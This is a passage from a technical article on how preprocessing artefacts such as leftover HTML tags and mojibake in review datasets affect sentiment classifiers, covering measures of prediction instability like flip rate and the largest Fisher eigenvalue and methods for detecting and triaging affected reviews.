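After training on cleaned questions, BERT lost 9.7 points on raw TREC, or about 49 of the 500 test questions. The same mismatch made almost no difference on SST-2, where BERT gained 0.11 points, or two of 1,821 sentences. It also made small gains on the other two datasets, which contain news articles and tweets. Miyajiwala and colleagues conclude that added tokens have little effect on BERT, which fits their results on these three datasets but contradicts their result on TREC.

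By token count, the cleaning removed about 8% of SST-2 and less than 6% of TREC, so the amount of text removed can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a TREC question has only about ten words, so each unexpected token makes up more of the input. Another is that nearly every raw question ends in a question mark, which was missing from the cleaned questions used to train BERT. The experiment can't test either explanation because it changed five things at once.

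Some of the loss on TREC may come from lower-casing rather than punctuation, because "Titanic" and "titanic" are different inputs to a model that distinguishes capitals. Miyajiwala and colleagues say that the lower-case version of BERT gave similar results, which counts against this explanation, but they don't publish its scores. The rule about single letters is meant to remove the "t" and "n" left over after the cleaning strips the backslash from `\t` and `\n`, but taken literally it also deletes the words "I" and "a".

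The SST-2 column is more relevant to review corpora, and its results are somewhat reassuring. But SST-2 sentences are short and contain no HTML tags, so the results don't show how a classifier trained on tidy sentences would perform on IMDB reviews full of markup. A train-by-test design like this one can measure how much a mismatch hurts performance, but separating the causes requires changing one feature at a time.

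### Formatting as a cue to the label

A classifier learns any feature that helps it separate the labels in its training data, including formatting. Suppose one script prepared most of the positive reviews and left the `<br />` tags in, while another prepared most of the negative ones and removed them. If nine out of ten training reviews with tags are positive, and the two labels are equally common overall, a tag is good evidence of a positive review. A model that weighs this evidence correctly, and treats it as independent of the wording, adds ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the raw-score gap in favour of positive. A negative review whose wording favours the negative label by 2.0 would therefore be classified as positive if it contained a tag.

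The test score may not reveal the problem. If the same scripts prepared the test reviews, the tag predicts their labels too, and accuracy goes up. The errors appear later, when someone cleans the reviews or uses the classifier on text from elsewhere. Counting the tags separately in positive and negative reviews would show whether they are associated with the label in a given corpus. The association could also be indirect, for example if unhappy reviewers wrote longer reviews with more paragraphs.

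Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, measured how readily models pick up cues of this kind from IMDB and Yelp reviews. They first gave the reviews random labels, 0 or 1, so that the wording predicted nothing. Next, they altered some or all of the training reviews labelled 1, for instance by adding and deleting spaces, and trained a classifier on the result. Finally, they tested it on new reviews labelled 1 and calculated

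learnability = accuracy on the altered reviews − accuracy on the same reviews without the alteration.

If the classifier has learned nothing about the alteration, the two accuracies are equal and the result is 0. If it relies only on the alteration, it labels every altered review 1 and every unaltered review 0, and the result is 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight alterations on BERT, two similar models (RoBERTa and XLNet), and an older network. They labelled the training reviews at random, then altered between 0.1% and 100% of those labelled 1. At 100%, every model learned every alteration almost perfectly, and some models learned the cue at much lower rates. This is direct evidence that classifiers can learn surface features of review text as cues. The effect would probably be weaker in practice, because the random labels left the models nothing else to learn. In a real corpus, they can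 use words such as "awful" and "wonderful" as well as a tag to predict the label.

*Documentation vs. Code Patterns* (Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim, 2026) provides better evidence from program code, using models that predict whether a software test should expect an error. The documentation often says when an error should occur. Deleting those statements hardly changed the models' accuracy. Even on the tests that had them, the largest drop was 0.54 points. The researchers then ranked the tokens by their influence on each prediction and replaced them with a placeholder, one after another, until the prediction changed.

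For a model with 110 million parameters, half of the changed predictions needed four replacements or fewer. The replacement that changed the prediction was a line break in 82% of cases when the ranking was made at a middle layer of the network, and in 43% when it was made at the input. A model with seven billion parameters typically changed its prediction only after about 200 replacements, or 90% of the tokens that the researchers allowed themselves to replace.

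The smaller model evidently depended on layout, but program code is only loosely comparable to reviews. Code has a line break after almost every statement, and replacing several of these breaks produces text unlike anything in the training data. That could change a model's output even if line breaks had never predicted the label. The effects of the replacements also accumulate, so the last one isn't solely responsible for the change.

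### Do artefacts that are easier to detect do more harm?

Zhang and colleagues used learnability to find out why some alterations damage accuracy more than others. In a separate experiment, they trained the models on normal reviews with their real labels and tested them on altered ones. They compared the change in accuracy with each alteration's learnability, averaged over the different training rates.

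On both review corpora, the alterations that models learned most easily also tended to reduce accuracy the most. The rank correlation between learnability and the change in accuracy was −0.643 on IMDB and −0.821 on Yelp, where −1 would mean that greater learnability always went with a larger loss. The correlations cover all 32 combinations of model and alteration for IMDB and all 28 for Yelp.

Three of the eight alterations resemble artefacts, though none was HTML markup or mojibake. The average learnability scores were as follows, with a higher score meaning that the alteration was easier to learn.

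| Alteration | Similar artefact | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces added or deleted at random | Faulty tokenising | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| Punctuation marks doubled | Doubled quotation marks | 1.50 | Excluded |
| Letters replaced with look-alikes, such as accented ones | Mojibake | 1.93 | 1.98 |

If the pattern extends to real artefacts, mojibake should do more harm than stray spaces. That seems plausible, because look-alike letters break a word into rare pieces, while a stray space often leaves most of the word intact. But heavy changes to the tokens could also explain the correlation, by making an alteration both easy to detect and harmful without the first causing the second. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal link.

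The Yelp results exclude doubled punctuation because Yelp reviewers already write phrases like "awesome!!", so the models' training data contained the alteration. IMDB's `<br />` tags raise the same problem. A classifier trained on the usual copy has processed thousands of them and may have learned to ignore them, so adding a few more to a test review could do much less harm than it would with a classifier trained on clean text.

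Zhang and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of normal and altered reviews. This tended to help more with alterations that were easier to learn, and the correlation between ease of learning and benefit was 0.756 on IMDB and 0.846 on Yelp. They altered both positive and negative reviews, because if they had altered only the positive ones, the training would have taught the models to use the alteration as a cue for the positive label.

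## Measuring prediction instability without an adversary

Prediction instability is the tendency of a review's predicted label to flip under small edits that should not change it. It needs to be measured for each review, because an average over a test set doesn't show which predictions are close to flipping. Three measures do this without an attack: the distance of the predicted probability from the decision threshold, the flip rate over a stated set of harmless edits, and the largest Fisher eigenvalue (λmax), which measures how fast the output probabilities can change around the review.

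### Distance from the threshold and flip rate

The distance from the decision threshold takes the least computation to measure because it needs only one run of the classifier. With two labels, the threshold is a probability of 0.5, so a review with a probability of 0.96 is 0.46 away from it. The gap between the two labels' raw scores is a more useful scale, because probabilities bunch up near 1. Hugging Face's two example sentences differ by only 0.04 in probability, but the gap for one is more than twice the gap for the other.

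Neither scale shows how far an edit would move the gap. Moving a comma might change the gap by 0.1 in one review and by 2 in another. Gaps are also hard to compare between models, because doubling both raw scores for every review would double every gap without changing any predicted label.

The flip rate measures the effect of edits directly. A tester makes m edited copies of one review, runs the classifier on each, and calculates

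flip rate = (copies whose predicted label differs from the original's) / m.

If 3 of 20 copies change label, the rate is 15%. The calculation uses only labels, so the rate is comparable between two models whose raw scores have different scales, provided both receive the same copies.

The flip rate means little without the list of edits. Changes to capitals or to the spacing around punctuation, for example, can't flip the predictions of uncased BERT, because its tokens stay the same. If half of the edits are of this kind, the flip rate can't exceed 50%, however unstable the prediction is. A short list also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a tester draws 20 edits at random from a much larger set and none flips the label, the true rate over the whole set could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

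Someone also has to check that none of the edits reverses the reviewer's opinion.

### The largest Fisher eigenvalue

λmax replaces the list of edits with a calculation. Joining the vectors of all the tokens in a review, known as embeddings, gives one long vector x. Suppose that x shifts by a small amount η. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the output probabilities move:

KL = Σ p(y|x) [log p(y|x) − log p(y|x+η)],

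where the sum runs over the labels y. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

For a small shift, a Taylor expansion gives

log p(y|x+η) ≈ log p(y|x) + ηᵀ∇log p(y|x) + ½ ηᵀ∇²log p(y|x) η,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to x and ∇² is the matrix of second derivatives. When this goes into the formula for KL, the log p(y|x) terms cancel. The gradient terms add up to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their total therefore can't change. The second derivatives, weighted by the probabilities, add up to −G, where

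G = Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ

is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. The result is

KL ≈ ½ ηᵀGη.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives it in this form. *Geometry Matters* (Datta, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which applied the method to reviews, omits the factor of ½ from its Taylor expansion and therefore from its result. This omission doubles the predicted divergence but doesn't affect G or the ranking of reviews by λmax, G's largest eigenvalue. Among all shifts of length ε, the largest divergence is about ½ε²λmax, as *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes. The shift that causes it points along the corresponding eigenvector.

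With two labels, the eigenvalue has a simple formula. Let z, the logit, be the positive raw score minus the negative one, and let p be the probability of the positive label. The softmax formula then gives ∇log p = (1−p)∇z and ∇log(1−p) = −p∇z, so

G = [p(1−p)² + (1−p)p²] ∇z∇zᵀ = p(1−p) ∇z∇zᵀ.

The matrix ∇z∇zᵀ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, the squared length of ∇z. Therefore

λmax = p(1−p) ‖∇z‖².

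The first factor measures uncertainty and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. The second measures how steeply the logit changes as the embeddings move. If the gradient has length 4, λmax is 4.0 at p = 0.5 and about 0.31 at p = 0.98.

The table adds a third invented review, with a steeper gradient. The fourth column gives the estimated shift needed to reach the threshold, which is the gap divided by the gradient's length. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant over that shift.

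| p | Gradient length | Raw-score gap | Shift needed to reach the threshold | λmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.98 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.98 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 0.27 | 4.0 |

The second and third reviews are equally safe judged by probability alone, but the third needs less than a third as much shift as the second to change label. However, λmax is the same for the third review as for the first, which is already on the threshold. λmax measures how fast the probabilities change, which is related to, but different from, how soon the label changes.

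The formula also assumes that the shift is small. A word swap moves an embedding by a fixed distance that may be large, and Zhang and colleagues' bound on the approximation error grows with the cube of that distance. The formula doesn't apply to deleting a `<br />` tag, because that shortens x by removing tokens.

λmax also describes the worst direction, which an ordinary edit is unlikely to take. If x contains d values, a shift in a random direction causes on average only 1/d of the maximum divergence in a two-label model. An IMDB review of average length, with 300 values per word, has a d of 64,500. Real edits don't move the embeddings in random directions, but they seldom move them in the worst one either. A review can therefore have a high λmax and a low flip rate.

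### Evidence from Yelp reviews

Datta and colleagues tested how closely λmax follows actual flips in three classifiers that were already old designs in 2020: a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM, and fastText, which averages a text's word vectors.

For the first test, they report sampling 1,000 reviews from the two-label Yelp set. They replaced about 10% of the words in a review at a time with neighbours in GloVe, a published collection of word vectors, and recorded the percentage of attempts that changed the prediction. For the second, they report moving the embeddings of each of 500 reviews along the eigenvector for λmax. They used a binary search to find the shortest shift that changed the label. The table shows the correlations with λmax.

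| Classifier | Flip rate under word swaps | Shortest shift that flips the label |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| fastText | 0.38 | −0.36 |
| LSTM | 0.38 | −0.39 |

All six correlations have the expected sign. Reviews with a higher λmax flipped more often and needed a shorter shift. Datta and colleagues call the relationship between λmax and flip rate strong, but a correlation of 0.38 means that λmax accounts for only 14% of the variation in flip rate, and only 9% for the CNN.

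The two sample sizes may be swapped. The paper reports a p-value (the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance) of about 10⁻¹⁸ for the LSTM's correlation of 0.38. That fits a sample of 500 reviews, but 1,000 would give a far smaller value. The p-values for the embedding shifts fit 1,000. Either way, the samples are large enough that chance is not a plausible explanation.

A bigger difficulty is that the word swaps could change a review's meaning. GloVe places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so opposites such as "good" and "bad" can be neighbours. Some of the flipped predictions may have been correct because the swap had changed the opinion in the review.

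It is also unclear whether λmax predicts flips better than the plain probability. The formula contains p(1−p), so λmax would correlate somewhat with flips even if every review had the same gradient length. Datta and colleagues don't report how well distance from the threshold correlates with flips, so we can't tell how much the gradient adds.

They also found that accuracy after word swaps was as high as 90% on reviews with a low λmax but fell below 20% on reviews with a high one. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so accuracy below 20% suggests that the test favoured swaps that had changed the prediction. If so, the test was closer to an attack than to a measurement of the flip rate over random edits. Part of the difference probably existed before the swaps, because classifiers make more mistakes on reviews near the threshold.

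For BERT, Datta and colleagues give only examples, and some involve a change of meaning. In one, a film's editing changes from the "best" to the "worst" the reviewer has seen, and the prediction changes from positive to negative. That review has a λmax of 0.78. Another BERT review, which they class as easy because its label stayed the same after several such reversals, has a λmax of 0.55, while one they class as difficult has 0.58. The CNN's examples differ much more, from 0.0008 for an easy review to 5.25 for a difficult one. A cut-off chosen for one model would therefore not work for the other.

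### Computing cost and Fisher bounds

Datta and colleagues left BERT out of the correlations because its eigenvalues took too much computation to find. The full matrix G has a row and a column for every value in x, so it has about 4.2 billion entries for the IMDB review with 64,500 values.

Finding the non-zero eigenvalues of G does not require building the full matrix, because G depends on only K gradients, one for each label. If these are the columns of a matrix Q, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the K probabilities, then G = QΛQᵀ. The much smaller K × K matrix Λ^½QᵀQΛ^½ has the same non-zero eigenvalues. In their work on Fisher information, Zhang and colleagues calculate that this reduces the computing time from the order of Kd² + d³ to the order of dK² + K³. A two-label classifier needs even less computation, because the formula p(1−p)‖∇z‖² requires only one run of the network and one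 gradient calculation, which is practical for BERT.

The measure, λmax, can still be slow when there are many labels. Zhang and colleagues timed it on 500 images from a set with 100 labels, using the image network ResNet18. λmax took 267 units of time (they don't specify the unit), compared with 83 for PGD, an attack that adjusts the pixels in repeated small steps, and 25 for CLEVER, an estimate of how steeply the model's loss changes. λmax should compare better with the other two on a sentiment classifier, where it needs one gradient instead of 100, but they timed no text models.

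Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on λmax. Let J be the matrix that contains the gradients of all the raw scores, and ‖J‖ the most by which it can stretch a vector. The version in their appendix is

λmax ≤ 2 · max p_k(1−p_k) · ‖J‖²,

where the maximum is over the labels k. The version in the main text lacks the 2 and is wrong for two labels. Suppose that the gradients of the two raw scores point in opposite directions and each has length 2. The gradient of z then has length 4, and ‖J‖² is 8. At p = 0.5, λmax is 4.0. The appendix's bound is also 4.0, but the main text's is only 2.0.

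The bound is useful because ‖J‖ can't exceed the product of the corresponding norms for the network's layers. A researcher can therefore calculate an upper limit on λmax from a model's design and weights, without trying any edits, but that limit may be far above the true value. Zhang and colleagues expected VGG16 to be the second least robust of four image networks, based on the formulas for ‖J‖. When they measured λmax on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, VGG16 had the lowest average of the four.

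A lower λmax also does not always mean that fewer attacks succeed. In the same comparison, a vision transformer had a lower average λmax than ResNet18 (0.61 against 0.77), but PGD attacks succeeded on 97% of images for the transformer and 89% for ResNet18. Wei and colleagues found a similar mismatch after training ResNet18 in six ways. The version trained with TRADES had the highest median λmax, 0.30, yet attacks succeeded against it less often than against three of the versions with lower medians. The two papers share authors and cover only images, so they are neither independent of each other nor direct evidence about reviews. They still give reason to doubt λmax as a way of ranking models. The Yelp correlations are more relevant to ranking reviews within one model.

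### Mixed opinions and damaged text

Datta and colleagues mostly describe fragile reviews as mixing praise and criticism. The IMDB review with a λmax of 5.25 calls the film a "toss up" that viewers will either enjoy or find dull. Replacing "favorite" with "preferred" changed the CNN's prediction from positive to negative, and so did replacing Kirsten Dunst's name with another actor's.

In another case, the wording itself was responsible for the high λmax. A negative review with a λmax of 5.47 says, sarcastically, that it is impressive the film was ever made. Changing the last "impressive" to "weird" left the prediction negative but reduced λmax to 0.445.

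They report no equivalent test for markup, which would involve removing the HTML tags and recalculating λmax. Their edits only replace words or remove a sentence. In the reviews they print, tags alone don't seem to make a prediction fragile. Two easy reviews, with λmax values of 0.0008 and 0.034, contain `<br />` tags, while the "toss up" review has none. But these are a few hand-picked examples, so they can't show whether tags raise λmax on average.

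Even a very high λmax wouldn't identify the cause, because the two-label formula uses only the probability and the length of the gradient. Take a review that praises the cast and condemns the script, with p = 0.55 and a gradient of length 4. Its λmax is 3.96. An enthusiastic review could have the same p and gradient, and therefore the same λmax, because mojibake has broken up its words of praise. To tell the two apart, one has to search for known artefacts or compare the raw and cleaned text.

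An analyst can split λmax by token, because the squared length of the gradient is a sum over the tokens, and calculate how much comes from the pieces of a `<br />` tag. A large share would mean that small changes to those embeddings affect the output, but not necessarily that removing the tag would change the label. This method also can't detect missing text, such as a verdict cut off by the length limit, because no token remains to measure.

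An artefact can even lower λmax. Suppose a review's wording gives a logit of 0.5 for the positive class, and the classifier has learned to add 2.2 for a tag, as in the earlier example of formatting as a cue. The tag raises the logit to 2.7 and the probability of the positive class from 0.62 to 0.94. If the gradient's length stays at 4, λmax falls from 3.8 to 0.9. The prediction now looks more stable, although most of the evidence for it comes from the tag.

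## Finding the affected reviews

Testers can't tell from a high instability score whether an artefact caused it, so they have to look for artefacts separately. The simplest detectors need only the text, while others also need a tokeniser, the labels or a trained model. Detectors that use labels or a model find features that a classifier could use or does use, and someone then has to decide whether they are artefacts.

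A false positive is a flagged review that doesn't contain the artefact, and a false negative is an affected review that the detector misses. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that contain the artefact. Recall is the share of affected reviews that the detector flags.

### Searching the text

Most markup follows a fixed pattern, so a short search rule can find it. The table gives a rule for each of five artefacts, with an invented example of each kind of error.

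| Artefact | Search rule | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML tag | `<`, then anything up to the next `>` | `I <3 the cast, but book > film` | `donebr br The`, after a script has deleted the punctuation |
| HTML code | `&`, then letters or digits, then `;` | `great R&B; awful rap` | `company#39;s`, which has lost its ampersand |
| Escaped line break | A backslash, then `n` | `C:\new` in a software review | `nI will never go back`, after a script has deleted the backslash |
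| Bracket code | `-LRB-` | A reviewer discussing the code itself | `-lrb-` in a lower-case copy |
| Split punctuation | A space before a comma | A reviewer who types that way | A split sentence without commas |

A narrower rule produces fewer false positives but misses more affected reviews. Searching only for `<br />` avoids flagging the heart in the first row but misses `<i>`. Using a decoder as a detector has similar risks. Python's built-in HTML decoder accepts codes without the final semicolon, so it would turn "this&not that" into "this¬ that", according to Debian's copy of *fixes.py*, a source file from the text-repair library ftfy. A detector that flags every review the decoder changes would wrongly flag a review containing that phrase.

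Split punctuation is easier to identify from the whole file than from a single review. One space before a comma may be a typing error, but if nearly every comma in a file has a space before it, a tokeniser almost certainly put them there.

Mojibake has no single pattern because the garbled characters depend on the original letter and the wrong encoding. ftfy's *Heuristics for detecting mojibake* describes how the library sorts the characters that occur in garbled UTF-8 text (403 by its count) into categories, then counts sequences that people seldom write, such as a lower-case accented letter followed directly by a currency symbol. A tester can use this count as a score for each review, though a restaurant review that gives a price as "rosé£6" could be a false positive.

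Checking that a file is valid UTF-8 wouldn't find this damage because, according to ftfy, a program can save garbled characters as valid UTF-8. The library itself misses most mix-ups between two encodings that use one byte per character, and mojibake from older Chinese, Japanese and Korean encodings. For example, if a program reads old Macintosh text as Windows text, "clichés" becomes "clichŽs", which ftfy would probably leave unchanged. Its developer also tried adding another European encoding, but found some false positives and no real examples that it fixed.

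Counting characters outside the basic English set can find damage that no one has written a rule for. It also flags correct text, such as the film title "Masculin, féminin" or a row of emoji, and it misses damage such as "Garc a Bernal", which contains only ordinary letters and spaces. A quick way to find new patterns of damage is to list the rarest characters in the corpus and read a few reviews that contain each one.

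### Measuring how the tokeniser splits a review

For a word-level model, the unknown-token rate is the number of unknown tokens in a review divided by the total number of tokens. Garbled words raise it, but so do rare surnames. The rate is of little use with BERT, because BERT's vocabulary includes all the pieces of a `<br />` tag.

Subword models need a different measure, the number of subword tokens per word. `company#39;s` raises it, because BERT splits the string into five tokens instead of three, but other artefacts lower it. If a script counts words by splitting at spaces, "don't" has three tokens per word and the treebank's `do n't` has two, so the damaged text looks better.

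Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, tested whether language models make more mistakes on text with badly split words. They calculated a penalty for every word that the tokeniser splits and gave whole words no penalty. Three of their four formulas use the vectors of the pieces. These formulas measure how unusual each vector is, how similar it is to the vectors of tokens that never occurred in training, and how far apart neighbouring pieces are. The fourth, the contextual penalty, uses the text before the word:

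penalty = (weight / k) × Σ (1 − P(piece | preceding text)),

where k is the number of pieces and P is the probability that the model gives to each piece. The weight is 2 for verbs, common nouns, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for other words. If a noun has two pieces with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the penalty is (2/2) × (0.9 + 0.1) = 1.0. "Antibiotics" gets a lower penalty in a sentence that has already mentioned bacteria, because the model then expects the word.

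Pawar and colleagues ran four models with up to eight billion parameters on seven datasets. For each of the 28 combinations, they tested whether the average penalty was higher for inputs the model got wrong. The contextual penalty, averaged over the three worst words in each input, was significantly higher at the 5% level in 17 combinations, compared with about 1.4 expected by chance. A plain count of split words was significantly higher in 12, and the other three penalties were in 10 to 13, so only the contextual penalty was clearly better than counting.

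None of the datasets Pawar and colleagues used contained reviews. The closest task was sorting short questions by answer type, and the contextual penalty was significant there for three of the four models. They describe their result as a correlation and bad word splitting as a weak cause of errors. Rare words tend to occur in difficult questions, which could explain part of the correlation. All four models split the name of the Raysko Praskalo waterfall and failed to place the waterfall in Bulgaria, but they may not have learned where it is.

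The penalties would also miss many artefacts in reviews, because Pawar and colleagues scored only words made entirely of the letters A to Z. "ClichÃ©s" and `#39;` would get no penalty, while an unusual but correct word could get a high one. The contextual penalty also needs a model that predicts text from left to right. BERT doesn't work that way, so a tester would have to get the probabilities from another model, which may split words differently.

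### Testing for an association with the label

Comparing how often an artefact appears under each label shows whether it could serve as a cue. Suppose 300 of 500 positive reviews contain a tag, but 200 of 500 negative ones do. The odds of a tag are 300/200 in positive reviews and 200/300 in negative ones, so the odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.667 = 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least this strong if tags and labels were unrelated.

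Testing many patterns produces some low probabilities by chance. With 100 patterns that have nothing to do with the label, a 5% threshold produces about five false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted patterns. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p ≤ (rank / m) × 0.05.

It accepts that pattern and every pattern with a smaller p-value. With 100 patterns, the tenth-smallest value must be at most 0.005 to satisfy the rule.

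Tags may be associated with a label only because reviews differ in length, so comparing reviews of similar length helps to avoid false positives. A test for this association misses any artefact that is equally common in both classes, such as a tag that pushes the verdict past the length limit.

### Combining attribution scores

Attribution scores estimate how much each token contributed to a model's prediction. A high score for one tag in one review could be noise, so researchers combine the scores from many reviews and look for patterns.

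Two groups tested this approach on IMDB by trying to recover ratings in the text, such as "3/10". Reviewers wrote these ratings themselves, so the results show how well the method finds a surface feature that a model uses, but they aren't evidence that tags or mojibake affect predictions.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained a BERT classifier on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that all contained a rating. They first confirmed that the classifier used the ratings by removing or changing them. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions, replacing it with 10 minus the original rating flipped 34%, and giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 flipped 38%.

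They then compared ways of finding the cause. Some methods score the tokens in the test review. Others retrieve the training reviews that most influenced the prediction, or that most resemble the test review, and can then identify important tokens in them. The table shows how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens.

| Method | Test reviews with a number in the top five |
|---|---|
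| Random choice | 1.7% |
| Gradients in the test review | 64% |
| Integrated gradients in the test review | 78% |
| Influential training reviews, all tokens weighted equally | 0% |
| Influential training reviews, with gradients | 98% |
| Similar training reviews, with a word-count classifier | 99% |

The six combined methods that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried found between 48% and 99% of the ratings. These percentages are a form of recall. The test can't measure precision because every review in it contained a rating. It also required reviews already known to contain the feature. A search rule can easily find reviews with `<br />` tags, but it is much harder to find reviews with an artefact that no one has noticed.

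In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) started from a more ordinary sample of 2,500 test reviews that their BERT classifier had labelled negative. They scored the tokens with a gradient method, kept the five highest in each review, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the reviews into five groups by those tokens. The leading terms in one group were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", while the other groups had words such as "terrible" and "boring".

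Search rules used to check the group found ratings in 245 of the 2,500 reviews. The group contained about 125 reviews, or about 5% of the sample. Its precision was 98% and its recall was 50%. Most of the reviews it missed had at most one digit among their top five tokens.

The search rules also produce errors, so the precision and recall are approximate. For example, one rule counts any number before the word "stars" as a rating, so it would match a complaint that a film's two stars have no chemistry.

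The result also depended heavily on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, precision fell to 13% and recall to 16%, although it put a number in the top five for 78% of Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test reviews. The two tests differ because a method can rank a digit highly in many reviews without those reviews forming a separate group. A tester who uses only one method could easily miss an artefact.

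No group had "br" among its top five terms. This is weak evidence that tags had little influence on these predictions, because Ebert and colleagues don't say whether they removed the tags before training.

A set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic contained something closer to a preprocessing artefact. A plot of the high-scoring tokens showed a tight cluster of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:" and a page title, though no one had written a rule to search for them. Software had generated these comments, which made up more than 1% of the test set.

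The clustering ignores word order, text length and token position, so it can't detect a verdict cut off by the length limit. It can also give false positives if a harmless token often appears among the high scores. Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked for this in a separate experiment on tweets by masking suspicious tokens. Masking "!" flipped 7.6% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% when a random token was masked.

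### Checking whether the model uses a pattern

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for patterns and then edits the text to test whether a model depends on them. The language model GPT-4o receives batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a short Python expression that is true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the expressions, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones.

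A program then runs the expressions on 5,000 training texts and tests whether each one is associated with the labels. It uses Fisher's exact test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Patterns that pass on 70% of the texts must pass again on the other 30%, which removes many chance findings. After further filtering, the ten highest-scoring patterns remain.

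The next stage tests the classifier, first by checking whether it predicts the associated label too often when a text has the pattern but the opposite label. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python expression confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

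The main test used MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, failed for both models. But that test had only 27 pairs of texts and a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so the failure may be a false negative.

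BERT was the only model tested for sentiment, trained once on IMDB and once on SST-2. Eight of the ten IMDB patterns and five of the ten SST-2 patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT exploited none of them. The average change in probability was 0.67 percentage points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2.

All twenty selected patterns were lists of opinion words, such as "stupid" and "crap" for negative reviews, and none involved markup. Ravuru and Srivastava don't print the full list of sentiment candidates, so GPT-4o may have proposed a tag pattern that a later filter removed. The lack of markup patterns doesn't show that BERT ignores `<br />`, because a tag that is equally common in both classes would fail the label test before BERT was tested on it.

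The result also doesn't show that BERT ignores opinion words, because the rewritten review had to express the same opinion, so its other words could have kept the prediction unchanged. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead erased the directions linked to eight of these patterns from the model's internal vectors, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%.

The pipeline can detect formatting. In a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, it found that Markdown headings were associated with the preferred answer on factual questions (odds ratio 2.83). But Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any model used the headings.

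Some of the expressions don't do what their descriptions suggest. One IMDB pattern is meant to find "favorite" in a negative context, but it accepts the letters "no" anywhere in the review, even inside "know". Several others split the text at spaces and look for an exact word, so they find "terrible" in SST-2, where a space comes before the full stop, but miss `terrible.<br` in a raw IMDB review. How a corpus is stored can therefore change what a detector finds.

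The rewriting step can also produce false positives, because GPT-4o may change more than the pattern. For tags, a script could make the edit instead without changing the reviewer's words.

### Triage

A tester can combine these detectors with an instability score to decide which reviews to read first. No one appears to have tested this combination on a review corpus, so the procedure below is a proposal.

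1. Run the search rules on the exact file that the classifier uses. Record the type, number and position of the artefacts in each review.
2. Calculate an instability score for each review, such as the flip rate or λmax, and mark the highest 10% as unstable. Choose the cut-off separately for each model.
3. Sort the reviews into the four groups in the table below.
4. Draw a random sample from each group and give it to two readers, without the group or the model's prediction.

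| | Unstable prediction | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Artefact flagged** | Compare with a cleaned copy first | Check whether the artefact is a cue to the label |
| **No artefact flagged** | Look for mixed opinions, missing text and missed artefacts | Estimate how many artefacts the rules miss |

Readers need to see the stored characters, because a web page would show `<br />` as a line break instead of a tag. They should record whether the artefact is real, whether it obscures the opinion and whether the review is mixed. They also need a list of known artefacts. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' user study, nine graduate students looked for words that the researchers had planted in IMDB reviews. With the best attribution method, the students identified only 47% of the planted words.

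Suppose the rules flag 2,000 of 10,000 reviews, and 320 of the flagged reviews are among the 1,000 unstable ones. Then 16% of flagged reviews are unstable, compared with 8.5% of the others. Artefacts may cause this difference, but flagged reviews may also be longer or more mixed, so the comparison should be repeated within groups of similar length.

The readers' findings have to be weighted by the size of each group. Suppose they read 100 reviews from each and find the following.

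| Group | Reviews | Artefacts found in 100 | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, unstable | 320 | 96 | 307 |
| Flagged, stable | 1,680 | 90 | 1,512 |
| Not flagged, unstable | 680 | 8 | 54 |
| Not flagged, stable | 7,320 | 1 | 73 |

An estimated 1,946 reviews are affected, or about 19% of the corpus. Simply pooling the 400 sampled reviews would give 49%. The rules have a precision of 1,819/2,000, or 91%, and an estimated recall of 1,819/1,946, or 93%. The recall is much less certain because it depends on a single artefact in the largest group. With one case in 100, the true rate in that group could be as high as 5.4% at the 95% confidence level, which would add more than 300 missed reviews and reduce the recall to about 80%. Extra reading is therefore most useful for the stable reviews without flags, even though they look the least suspicious.

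## How artefacts distort robustness scores

If one review in five contains a tag, the measured attack success rate could be too high, too low or unaffected, depending on what the tags do at each step between the stored text and the reported number. Most of the effects described for those steps are inferred from how attack programs work rather than measured.

### From stored text to attack success rate

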